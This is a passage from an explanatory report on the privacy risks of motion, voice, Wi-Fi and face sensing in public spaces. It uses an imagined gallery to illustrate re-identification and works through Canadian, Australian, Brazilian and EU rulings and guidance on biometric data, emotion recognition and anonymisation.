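It is unclear how long these limits will last. Todt and colleagues suspect that the radar and Wi-Fi classifiers learned differences between recording sessions rather than between people. They note that developers had almost no recordings from repeated sessions to train on, and they expect better systems now that such recordings exist. If a gallery keeps visitors' skeleton data for ten years, the software available in 2036 could be used to identify them.

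### Why 199 people are not a city

In the tests, the software had to identify which of 199 known people had just walked past. On a street, it would also have to determine whether a passer-by is on file at all, and most are not. If a city has templates for 199 people and the software wrongly matches 1% of 100,000 strangers who walk past the sensor, it produces 1,000 false alarms. Even if all 199 people also walked past and the software recognised every one of them, only about one alarm in six would be correct. The 1% is assumed for illustration, but the problem remains unless the error rate is tiny.

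Accuracy also depends on the number of candidates. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 134 papers on motion data from virtual and augmented reality headsets, points out that 50% accuracy is worthless with two candidates but remarkable with 55,000. Only one of the studies it reviewed measured how its results changed as the number of candidates grew.

The participants in the Karlsruhe sample were 23 years old on average, and none needed help to walk. A more varied crowd, however, would contain more people who are easy to tell apart, such as someone with a limp or a very tall man. They may be recognisable even when the average visitor is not.

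### Wi-Fi as a sensor

Wi-Fi routers can be used to observe people, though few people realise it. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers have been able to steer their signal towards a particular phone or laptop, a technique known as beamforming. To help the router aim, the device regularly sends back a compressed report of how the signal arrives. A body in the room alters the signal and therefore the report. The reports are unencrypted, so anyone within range can collect them with ordinary equipment and without the network's password. A person can be observed without carrying a phone, as long as other people's devices are sending reports.

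*BFId* was the first attempt to identify people from these reports. The team recorded 197 people, obtained usable reports for 161 and identified those 161 with 99.5% accuracy. The software was trained only on normal walks but still reliably recognised people who carried a crate or hurried. Its accuracy was usually below 5% when it was trained on reports from one position in the room and tested on reports from another.

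The researchers worried that the software might be recognising the state of the room at a particular hour instead of the person. To check, they gave it recordings of the empty room from just before each participant came in. If the software had been relying on the room, it would have named the person who came before or after. It did so in only 2.3% of cases, even with two guesses.

That was a sensible check, but it could not rule out that the software was recognising clothing, shoes or the contents of people's pockets. In the later *MultiGait* tests, the same software identified people correctly at most 1.2% of the time when they returned for another session. There is good evidence that Wi-Fi can tell people apart on the same day, but very little so far that it can recognise a large group of them months later.

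### Movement in virtual reality

In 1977, Cutting and Kozlowski tested whether people could recognise their friends by movement. They attached markers to eight points on the bodies of six people who knew each other. Friends identified them from the moving markers alone 38% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The strongest result across different days comes from virtual reality. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. The recordings captured only the movements of the head and both hands. The software trained on five minutes of play per person. Given 100 seconds of new movement, it picked the right player out of all 55,541 in 94% of cases, compared with 73% for ten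 seconds and 48% for two. The new movement almost always came from a different day from the training data.

The software identified players partly by body size. Measurements that reflect height and arm length provided about 12 bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 12 bits can distinguish about 4,000 people (2¹²). Telling 55,541 players apart takes nearly 16 bits, and most of the information the software used came from how they moved.

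The game was close to ideal for identifying people, which helps explain why software could recognise one player among 55,541 but struggled with 199 walkers. A headset and two controllers report their positions precisely, and every player reacts to the same kinds of blocks, so the software compares similar movements. Many players had also practised until their movements were very consistent. The software recognised players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, but did significantly worse with those who had five or fewer. The gait software in Karlsruhe, by contrast, rescaled every silhouette to the same size, which removed much of the information about height.

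The imagined gallery falls somewhere between these cases. A visitor who comes twice a year has no practised routine for the software to recognise, but the log stores the positions of her joints, from which anyone can calculate her height and arm length. Depth cameras estimate joint positions less precisely than a headset reports its own position, so 12 bits of identifying information is probably too high an estimate. Even 6 bits would narrow the day's 600 visitors to about ten candidates.

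### An installation that picks revealing movements

An interactive space can also prompt the movements that identify people best. For *Person Identification from Contextual Motion*, Kviatkovsky, Rivlin and Shimshoni (2026) built a system that shows a moving object on a screen and records how a person tries to intercept it. They collected 4,476 recordings from 22 people responding to 15 cues.

The system starts with a probability for each person it has on record. After each response, it multiplies each person's probability by how likely that person was to move in this way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose only Anna and Ben are on record, and they start with equal probabilities. If the first movement is four times as likely from Anna as from Ben, her probability rises to 80%. A second movement that is also four times as likely from Anna raises it to 94%.

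The system chooses each new cue to maximise mutual information, which is how much the response should reveal, on average, about who is present. Everyone might reach similarly for a slow object in the centre of the screen, so that cue would be of little use. An object that flies off to the upper left may distinguish people who step from people who stretch.

The paper reports high recognition rates, but in a small group of 22 people. It also suggests a version of the game Fruit Ninja that would choose its fruit both to entertain players and to identify them. Players would have no obvious way of noticing that they were being identified. The paper recommends replacing video with skeletons "without compromising privacy", which is odd because, although skeletons hide what people look like, the paper is about using them to identify people.

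### Health, age and gender

Anyone who can train software to recognise people from movement can also train it to infer other things about them. According to Ibragimov and colleagues, this can often be done with the same data and algorithm by changing only the labels, for example from participant numbers to "woman" or "man". The studies in their survey inferred gender, age, health conditions, breathing and heart rate, stress and attention.

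Far fewer studies have tried to infer people's health or demographics from motion than to recognise them. Of 62 surveyed papers that tried to extract private information from motion data, 49 studied recognition, eight studied health and physiology, and eight studied demographics. Only three used full-body movement, which is what a depth camera in a gallery records. The survey shows that such inferences are possible, but gives little evidence of how often they would be right in a room full of strangers.

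In the *MultiGait* recordings of people walking, software identified participants' stated gender from depth images with up to 99.7% accuracy. Using lidar, it sorted people into five height bands correctly up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It could barely estimate age, probably because everyone was between 18 and 34. Age should be easier to estimate in a gallery with visitors aged 6 to 86.

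### Voices

Speaker recognition has become much more accurate. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a standard test made from YouTube recordings of celebrities, an older type of template had an equal error rate of 8.8% and a later neural network reduced this to 0.8%. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) reached 0.35% with only four seconds of speech per sample.

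Celebrities on YouTube usually speak one at a time and close to a microphone. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems under 11 more varied conditions, including distant microphones, background noise, overlapping speakers and unfamiliar accents. The best system had an average error of 10%. The paper notes that a system of the same type had an error of 0.14% on the standard test.

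Two of the conditions matter particularly in a gallery, where people talk over each other and rarely say much at once. These are average errors across all 18 systems, each from two sets of recordings:

| Condition | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Half a second of speech | 31% and 36% |
| Three seconds of speech | 5% and 16% |
| Slight overlap with other speakers | 5% and 15% |
| Heavy overlap with other speakers | 18% and 30% |

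Voice recognition is unlikely to identify someone who only says "wow", but it may identify someone who spends five minutes next to a microphone explaining the artwork to her children.

Small error rates still produce many mistakes when the software searches a large collection. If the gallery compared one visitor's voice with those of the other 599 visitors that day, an error rate of 0.35% would produce about two false matches, and a rate of 10% about 60. Against a year's 180,000 visits, the same rates would produce about 630 and 18,000. A stricter threshold would reduce these numbers but miss more genuine matches. Borodin and colleagues' system rarely made mistakes on pairs of recordings from the standard test, but when it searched a large, more difficult collection for other recordings of the same speaker, about 23% of its top results belonged to someone else.

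Voices change slowly, which gives them an advantage over walks for recognising returning visitors. *InterBias-SV* (2026) compared recordings made up to five years apart. The average error across 12 systems was 16.8% with no gap and 17.6% after five years. These error rates are high, but they barely rose over time, so a stored voice template could still be useful five years after it was made.

### What a transcript gives away

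The gallery could convert speech to text and delete the sound, since nobody can compute a voice template from a transcript. But the words often identify people more directly than the voice did. "Come here, Marta" contains a name. "I have to be back at the clinic by three" suggests a job or an illness. If the speaker also mentions a sister in Porto and a cello lesson, anyone who knows her would recognise her.

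Speaker labels make it easier to identify people from a transcript. Software that splits a recording into "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" groups together everything each person said. Each remark might fit thousands of people, but the combination can identify the speaker. The transcript may also reveal private information about people who never came to the gallery, such as a colleague whose divorce two visitors discuss.

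Time stamps allow the gallery to combine transcribed speech with its other logs. If someone says "Marta, look at this" at 14:11:32 and one tracked skeleton turns round a second later, the gallery has probably learned the name of visitor 417. The match may be wrong, because speech recognition makes mistakes in a noisy room and someone other than Marta may have turned round. The log could then attach Marta's name to a stranger's conversation about medication.

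### When a path belongs to only one person

The gallery could delete the skeletons and the speech and keep only where each visitor went. Nobody could recognise a gait from that path, but a path can still be unique. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) analysed 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location only by the hour and the nearest phone mast. Four random points from a person's record were enough to distinguish 95% of people from everyone else. Making the places and times less precise reduced this percentage only slowly.

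Their data covered a whole country for more than a year, whereas the gallery has one room and 20-minute visits, so its paths need a calculation of their own. Suppose the log keeps only the minute when a visitor came in and the first three different zones she visited. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes. There are 12 choices for the first zone, 11 for the second and 10 for the third, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible orders. Together they give

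480 × 1,320 = 633,600 combinations.

There are 633,600 possible combinations and only 600 visitors a day. If every combination is equally likely, the chance that visitor 417 is the only one that day with their combination is (1 − 1/633,600)⁵⁹⁹, or 99.9%. Every visitor's record would be unique on about three days out of four.

Real visitors are less evenly spread. They come in through the same door, go towards the same bright screen and arrive after lunch, and many come with someone else. The next table adds these habits one at a time, with invented but plausible numbers.

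| Assumption | Combinations | Unique records |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors spread evenly over all minutes and orders | 633,600 | 99.9% |
| Everyone starts in the zone by the door and takes one of four equally popular routes | 1,920 | 73% |
| In addition, everyone arrives within the same four hours | 960 | 54% |
| In addition, half the visitors come in couples who stay together | 960 | 31% |

Couples make a big difference because two people who walk in together and stay side by side have the same record, however many combinations are possible. Crowding can therefore protect people quite well, but not equally. A visitor who comes alone at ten in the morning and heads straight for the far corner is still unique under any of these assumptions, unless someone else does exactly the same.

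The protection also disappears quickly if the gallery records more. Suppose it adds the minute each visitor leaves, spread evenly over 20 possibilities. If everyone arrives in the same four hours and nobody comes as a couple, the share of unique records rises from 54% to 97%. A second-by-second log of each visitor's zone contains far more detail, and even couples separate for a few seconds.

A unique record identifies a visitor only if somebody knows enough about her to find it. Whether that is likely enough to matter is also a legal question, but the knowledge needed can be ordinary. A friend who arranged to meet her at 14:05 and saw her walk to the first three zones could pick out her record and learn where she spent the rest of her visit.

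## Face analysis and emotion recognition that keep no images

A friend can look up a visitor's path only if the gallery has stored it. Operators of face-analysis cameras often say they store no pictures, only a guess at each passer-by's age, sex or mood. Whether that is true, and how much it protects people, depends on what the software does with a face.

Face detection finds faces in an image. Classification sorts each detected face by attributes such as age band or sex. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions, usually by sorting expressions into a few categories such as happy, angry and surprised. Face recognition works out whether two images show the same person, and is the only one of these tasks that requires a biometric template.

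| Task | Possible output for visitor 417 | Template needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | A box around her face | No |
| Classification by age or sex | "Female, 38 to 43" | No |
| Emotion recognition | "Happy, 70%" | No |
| Face recognition | "Same person as last Thursday" | Yes |

A product may create face templates even when its task does not require them. If a gallery visitor looks away from the screen and back, a simple detector counts her twice. The software can avoid this by tracking her face, or by computing a template each time and checking whether it matches the last one, which is face recognition on a small scale. Both methods would give the gallery the same count and age estimates, so it could not tell from the results which one its supplier had chosen.

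### The argument from milliseconds

Operators of these systems say that the software deletes each image within milliseconds and that the data it keeps do not name anyone. They also argue that, legally, holding data so briefly does not count as collecting them, and that data that do not name anyone are not personal. If all of these claims are correct, the operator has collected no personal data and does not need anyone's consent.

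If the factual claims are true, these systems protect privacy considerably, because a deleted image cannot be stolen and an age band cannot be used to recognise someone later. But an operator can be wrong about its own system, and regulators in Canada and Australia have rejected the legal claims.

### Cadillac Fairview's mall directories

Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest shopping mall owners, had touch-screen maps in its Canadian malls, with an inconspicuous camera behind the glass at the edge of each screen. Between 31 May and 31 July 2018, it ran face-analysis software called Anonymous Video Analytics on the maps in 12 malls. Shoppers found out when a screen in Calgary displayed some of its program code, including the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer", and someone posted a photograph on Reddit.

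The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), conducted with the privacy commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia, describes how the company's face analysis software worked. The software detected a face, cut out the image around it and gave it a random number. It then converted the image into a numerical representation and overwrote the image, all within milliseconds. It also estimated the probability that the face belonged to each of eight age groups and to a man or a woman. In one example, it gave a visitor a 54% chance of being 38 to 43 and a 33% chance of being 48 to 53. The age groups had gaps between them, so none included a person of 45.

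Cadillac Fairview told the investigators that it kept only the anonymous estimates. A professor it had hired examined parts of the code and agreed. But he mentioned in his report that the system used FaceNet, a program for recognising faces. The investigators then obtained the database of Mappedin, the company that supplied the directories. It contained 5,061,324 numerical representations of faces, or about 80,000 for each day of the pilot. The database stored each one with the estimated age and sex, the mall, directory, camera and time.

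Nobody knows how many people these represent, since a shopper who walked away and came back received a new number. Mappedin could not explain why it had kept them. The programmer responsible had left, and the server was officially out of service, though the investigators found it could easily be switched back on. Mappedin also had 16 hours of video, some with sound, from calibrating the system.

The commissioners found that Cadillac Fairview had collected personal information at several points:

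- The image of a face is personal information, and the company collected it even though the software held it only for milliseconds, because the software used it in that time.
- Creating the numerical representation was a further collection. The representation came from one particular person's face, and the software used it to tell that person from others.
- An estimate of age and sex would not be personal information by itself. It became personal here because the database linked it to a face template, a place and a time, which together created a "serious possibility" of identification.

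They found no evidence that anyone had tried to identify shoppers, but they still regarded the templates as sensitive because anyone who holds one can compare it with the many photographs of faces online. They thought the company needed express consent, and that a sticker on the mall door about video recording for "safety and security" was not enough to obtain it.

The commissioners accepted that the malls could follow phones from zone to zone by Wi-Fi. They did not consider these records personal, because the supplier had scrambled the device identifiers and there was no serious possibility of linking them to the phones' owners.

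The case is a strong reason not to take an operator's description of its system on trust. It is weaker evidence about the law on momentary capture, because the templates alone would have been enough for a finding against Cadillac Fairview. The company rejected the findings, but it had already switched off the software, and it deleted the data except what it needed for legal reasons. It refused to promise to ask for opt-in consent if it used the technology again.

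Shoppers who sued have not succeeded so far. On 21 August 2026, the British Columbia Court of Appeal refused to let their claim proceed as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected (Mach, 2026, *BCCA*). The proposed class was everyone who had looked at one of the directories. The court agreed with a 2025 ruling that the plaintiffs had not shown that an identifiable class of at least two people existed, that its members' claims raised common issues, or that a class action was the best way to deal with them. Justice Mayer added that it was "not apparent that any damage has been occasioned" by the companies' conduct.

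The court decided whether thousands of people could sue together, not whether the system was lawful. The commissioners had already decided whether the company complied with privacy statutes. The ruling still matters in practice, because hardly anyone would go to court alone over a template, and a shopper who did would struggle to prove that one of five million nameless entries had been hers.

### The billboards at Union Station

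The same dispute arose again in Toronto in November 2025, when another Reddit post drew attention to cameras in advertising screens outside Union Station. A notice on the screens disclosed the software. Global News' *Canada’s privacy commissioner probing facial detection ads near Union Station* (2025) reports that Cineplex Digital Media, the owner at the time, said the system only detected a person's presence and estimated their age and sex, processed everything within milliseconds, and stored no images or personal data.

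The advertising industry thought the fuss was unjustified. Haynes (2025), in *Toronto DooH Screens Trigger Privacy Fuss Over Absolutely Nothing*, argues that the screens detect face-shaped patterns but cannot tell whose faces they are. He calls this "just a more sophisticated way of counting people" than a person with a clicker, and rates the privacy threat at 1 on a scale of 1 to 10. He considers smartphone apps that track their users' location much worse. He also points out that the commissioners never found Cadillac Fairview identifying anybody, and that the company described the stored data as strings of numbers.

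Haynes is right that detection differs from recognition, and if Cineplex described its system accurately, it was much less intrusive than the mall directories. His point about strings of numbers is a weak defence, because a biometric template is also a string of numbers. The public cannot check Cineplex's description. Charles Finlay, a cybersecurity specialist at Toronto Metropolitan University, told Global News that accepting a company's word for what it stores is "a leap of faith". Cadillac Fairview had given similar assurances, perhaps sincerely, while its supplier was filling a database.

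Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether the screens comply with PIPEDA. By then an American company, Creative Realities, owned the business. The commissioner has announced no findings, and the case appears to be still open. It could settle whether a system that creates no templates needs express consent, which the mall case left unresolved. By the commissioners' reasoning in 2020, such a system still collects personal information for as long as it holds the image. But they required express consent largely because templates are sensitive, so a system without them might need only a clear notice and a way to avoid the camera.

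### Twenty seconds at 7-Eleven, four milliseconds at Bunnings

Australian decisions deal more directly with whether an organisation that holds an image of a face only briefly has collected it. From June 2020 to August 2021, customers of the convenience chain 7-Eleven could rate their visit on tablets in 700 stores. The tablet photographed them at the start and end of the survey. It kept each picture for about 20 seconds, then sent it to a server, where it remained for seven days. Software on the server turned each picture into a "faceprint", estimated the customer's age and sex, and compared the faceprint with all the others from the same tablet in the past 20 hours. The chain wanted to discard ratings from people who filled in the survey repeatedly.

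7-Eleven argued that this was not personal information because it did not use the faces to identify, monitor or track anyone. It added that the same photograph produced a different faceprint each time, so nobody could match faceprints outside the supplier's system. Falk (2021), then Australia's information commissioner, rejected the argument in *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd*. She held that identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a group, which the system had to do to detect repeat customers. She also found that holding a photograph on a tablet for 20 seconds counted as collection, as did creating a faceprint from it.

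This reading of "identify" covers what earlier sections called singling out, so under it data can be personal without a name. Recognising a customer on one tablet for 20 hours arguably does her little harm, but 7-Eleven had set no date for deleting the faceprints. It could also have asked customers whether they had already answered, which would have been less intrusive, though less reliable.

In April 2023, 7-Eleven notified the OAIC, the office that enforces Australia's privacy law, that its supplier had accidentally switched the function back on in 54 stores. It was enabled by default on new tablets, which took 45,874 pictures over about a year before anyone noticed. The supplier has since added a central switch that overrides the settings of individual tablets and an hourly check that the function is off.

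The hardware chain Bunnings kept face data for far less time. Between 2018 and 2021 it used face recognition in more than 60 stores to find people on a list of those it associated with violence, theft or other misconduct. The system compared every customer with the list and deleted the data of those who did not match. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings’ use of facial recognition technology*, this took 4.17 milliseconds on average. The imagined gallery's depth camera records a frame every 33 milliseconds, about eight times as long.

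Australia's privacy commissioner ruled in 2024 that Bunnings had broken the law, and the company took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Sparke Helmore's *Bunnings’ use of facial recognition* sets out the company's argument that it converted faces to numbers and checked them against the list only to decide whether to collect information, and that it collected nothing about people who did not match. The tribunal disagreed in its decision of 4 February 2026. It found that the system had created information about these people and held it in working memory in order to use it, and that the law has "no minimum temporal threshold for collection".

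Bunnings still won on the main issue. Australian law allows an organisation to collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with serious unlawful activity or a serious threat to safety. The tribunal accepted that repeat offenders were a real danger to staff and customers, that face recognition helped to find them and that no less intrusive measure worked as well. It also counted the rapid deletion in Bunnings' favour when it weighed the intrusion against the benefits, because deletion reduced the risk of misuse.

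The tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had neither told customers properly nor carried out a formal risk assessment. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*, the commissioner says she has not appealed and that retailers should treat the ruling as a case study, not "a green light". A similar case about the retailer Kmart is still before the tribunal, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

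The imagined gallery could not rely on the exception that applied to Bunnings to estimate its visitors' ages or moods, because doing so would not prevent any crime. It could use fast deletion to argue that its system is proportionate, but not that the system falls outside Australian law.

### When facial data count as biometric in Europe

European law separates two issues that were conflated in the mall case: whether data are personal, and whether they belong to the "special categories" that need extra protection, such as data about health and religion. The GDPR prohibits the use of special-category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

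The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A template computed from a photograph of a face normally meets this definition, although an ordinary photograph does not. A gait template can also qualify, because the definition covers behaviour. Biometric data become a special category only when an organisation processes them to uniquely identify someone.

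In 2019 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidance for the EU's data protection authorities, applied this definition to cameras in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices*. It adopted the final text in January 2020. The guidelines use the example of a shop owner who wants to match advertisements to customers' age and sex. If the system only detects these characteristics to classify people, and creates no templates to identify them, it does not process special-category data. If the shop wants to recognise customers when they come back or walk up to another screen, the system processes special-category data from the outset.

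Many people are uneasy about these screens because they classify people, so the first half of the example is more lenient than it may look in isolation. But it offers the operator less than the argument about keeping images for only milliseconds would. The camera still processes an image of an identifiable person, so the GDPR applies and the shop needs a legal basis, though not necessarily consent.

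On this test, a Union Station screen that worked as its owner described would fall outside the special categories. 7-Eleven's tablets would probably fall within them, because they were meant to recognise returning customers. Cadillac Fairview's directories are harder to classify. Their software created templates, but apparently only to tell apart the faces in front of the screen at one moment, and lawyers could argue about whether that is unique identification.

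### Measuring reactions on platforms

Some operators also want to know how people feel about what they see. In ShareArt, cameras estimated museum visitors' moods. In April 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, introduced platform doors with built-in advertising screens and cameras. Software estimated the sex and age of the people facing an advertisement and labelled their reaction as happy, dissatisfied, surprised or neutral.

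Idec, a Brazilian consumer organisation, sued. ViaQuatro replied that the system produced only statistics and did not identify anybody. Within months, a judge ordered the cameras turned off. In 2021 a court banned ViaQuatro from using them without passengers' consent and ordered it to pay 100,000 reais in damages, which an appeal court raised to 500,000 reais in 2023. Passengers could hardly avoid being analysed, since they had to face the doors to board the train.

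*WIRED* reported in June 2024 that Network Rail, which owns Britain's railway infrastructure, had tested AI cameras at eight stations over about two years. The report drew on documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Most of the tests concerned safety and crime, such as people on the tracks or stolen bicycles. In one, cameras photographed people near the ticket barriers, and Amazon's image-analysis service estimated their age, sex and emotions. The documents suggested that the results could be used to measure passenger satisfaction and increase income from advertising and shops. The head of the company that supplied the technology told *WIRED* that the emotion analysis had stopped during the trial and that the system had stored no images while that analysis was active. But Amazon's service runs on remote servers, so the pictures would have left the station before anyone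 deleted them.

### Whether a face shows what someone feels

Developers usually train emotion recognition software to predict the labels, such as "angry" or "happy", that people have given to pictures of faces. Software that agrees with the labellers 95% of the time is good at estimating how a face looks to other people, but it may still be poor at estimating what the person feels, because the labellers were guessing too.

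In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who had previously disagreed about the nature of emotion, reviewed whether facial expressions are reliable and specific evidence of emotion. An expression is reliable evidence of anger if angry people usually make it, and specific evidence if other people usually do not. Adults in urban, mostly Western studies scowled when angry about 30% of the time, which is more often than chance, but they usually did something else with their faces. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

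Some invented numbers show how this would affect the gallery's statistics. Suppose 30 of the day's 600 visitors are annoyed, and 30% of them, or nine people, scowl. Suppose also that 10% of the other 570, or 57 people, scowl because they are trying to make out shapes in the dark. Even if the software detects every scowl correctly, it reports 66 annoyed visitors, of whom only nine are annoyed, and misses the other 21 who are. A better camera or a larger neural network would not help, because the software already detects scowls perfectly.

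Later work has mostly supported the sceptics. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that had measured people's faces while they felt one of six basic emotions. The full predicted expression appeared in about 13% of cases, rising to 23% when partial expressions were included. People who reported stronger feelings tended to show stronger expressions, with a correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

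The best evidence on the other side is probably *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen and colleagues. They used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations across the world, such as at weddings or in front of fireworks. But they did not record what anyone in the videos felt. English speakers in India had labelled the expressions used to train the main network, so its classifications reflected their assumptions about what a face means.

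An operator that wants to know which of two artworks people enjoy more doesn't need an accurate reading of each visitor. Averaging thousands of faces can reveal a difference even when the signal is weak, provided the errors are the same for both works, but they may well differ. A bright projection makes people squint, and a work that attracts school classes will collect more smiles than one that attracts bereaved visitors. Errors can also depend on whose face is being analysed. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Lauren Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems, and both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. One system did so even when the players smiled equally.

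Microsoft stopped offering emotion recognition in its general face-analysis service in 2022, partly because scientists do not agree on how to define emotions. A gallery that wants to know whether visitors enjoyed themselves would do better to ask some of them as they leave.

### The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's because it does not require that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The Act therefore covers a camera that infers moods from faces, even if it creates no biometric templates.

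The Act's introductory recitals distinguish between an expression and an emotion. Software that detects a smile, a raised voice or a quick hand movement is doing emotion recognition only if it uses these signs to infer an emotion. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions. In the imagined gallery, a wall that turns yellow when the software infers that someone is happy would meet the definition, but one that turns yellow whenever someone smiles would not. Visitors would see no difference, and the two versions might use the same classifier, so the rules that apply could depend on whether the log records "smiling" or "happy". Inferring nervousness from a visitor's posture or voice would also count, but inferring it from a written transcript would not, since text is not biometric data.

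Three sets of rules apply to emotion recognition, and the EU delayed one of them this year. Amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems in areas the Act lists, including emotion recognition, by 16 months, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
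| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition elsewhere | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban protects employees and students, not customers, but gallery attendants are employees, and a camera that estimates visitors' moods will pick up their faces too. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban does not cover a supermarket that uses cameras to detect suspicious customers, provided that it does not track its employees. Similarly, a gallery would have to make sure that its software ignored attendants' faces. It is less clear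 what the gallery should do about a school class that visits with a teacher.

Emotion recognition is allowed outside work and education, but the organisation using it must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The same duty applies to biometric categorisation. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, defines this as sorting people into categories by their biometric data. There is an exception for sorting that is a strictly necessary, minor part of another commercial service. Screens like those at Union Station would therefore probably need a notice in the EU, even if they only estimated age and sex.

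Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the organisation must also comply with data protection law and that systems for detecting or investigating crime are exempt, subject to safeguards. The amendments gave some existing generative AI systems until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, but gave no extra time to cameras already estimating moods. The organisation must give people the information by the time they are first exposed. In the imagined gallery, a sign beside the main screen would come too late if the face camera could already see visitors at the door.

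## When a behavioural log counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. If the imagined gallery's log is anonymous, the gallery can keep it for ever, sell it or publish it, and visitors have no right to see it or have it deleted. Many operators therefore describe their data as anonymous, though some mean only that they have removed the names.

### Anonymous, pseudonymised and aggregate data

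Data are anonymous if nobody can be identified from them by means reasonably likely to be used. Data are pseudonymised if the controller has replaced identifiers with codes and stores the information linking codes to people separately and securely. Aggregate data describe groups and contain no record for any individual.

Suppose visitor 417 is a woman called Marta who bought her ticket online. The gallery could store her visit in several ways:

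| What the gallery stores | Kind of data |
|---|---|
| "Marta, entered 14:05, zones 1, 4 and 7" | Personal data |
| "K7Q2, entered 14:05, zones 1, 4 and 7", plus a separate list showing that K7Q2 is Marta | Pseudonymised data, which are still personal for the gallery |
| The same line after the gallery has destroyed the list | Possibly anonymous |
| "Zone 7, 14:00 to 15:00: 31 visitors" | Aggregate, and probably anonymous |

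Destroying the list is not always enough to make the log anonymous. A path can be unique, as the earlier calculation showed, so anyone who knows when Marta came in and where she went first may still find her line in the log.

Aggregate data are not always anonymous. "Zone 11, 10:00 to 11:00: 1 visitor" is an aggregate figure, but an attendant may remember who that visitor was.

### One log, two holders

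The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from people who had lost money. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. Its privacy statement did not mention Deloitte, and some of the people affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions.

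The European Data Protection Supervisor found against the Single Resolution Board (SRB), but the EU's General Court annulled that decision in April 2023. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026), the Court of Justice agreed with the SRB on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

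The SRB lost on the duty to inform. When an organisation collects personal data from people, it has to tell them who will receive it. The comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them, so it made no difference what Deloitte could do with them later. This seems sensible, because people can't consider the recipients when deciding whether to comment unless they already know who they are.

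Suppose a gallery gives a university records of visitors' paths, labelled with codes, and keeps the list that links the codes to tickets. The records may be anonymous for the university, which could then study them without complying with the GDPR. They remain personal data for the gallery, which should have told visitors when it recorded their paths that it would share them with the university.

An organisation cannot avoid the GDPR by hiring a company that doesn't know who the data describe. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) contrast a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis with a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The agency works on the retailer's behalf, so the records are personal data for both if the retailer can identify the customers. The institute decides for itself what to do with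 the extracts, so whether they are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify the patients. The gallery's technology supplier is a processor, like the agency, so the behavioural log is personal data for the supplier if the gallery can identify the visitors.

Data can also become personal when a recipient passes them on. If the university is reasonably likely to give the paths to a company that may be able to identify visitors, the EDPB considers the paths personal for that transfer and, indirectly, for the university.

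### Who might identify a visitor, and how

The EDPB adopted these guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 to update advice from 2014. Comments closed on 30 October, and the final version may differ. The guidelines are not law, but the authorities that enforce the GDPR wrote them together, so an operator who ignores them takes a risk.

In the guidelines, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. The EDPB gives the example of a street seen on live CCTV. Several people are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. That description identifies the person, even if nobody watching knows their name.

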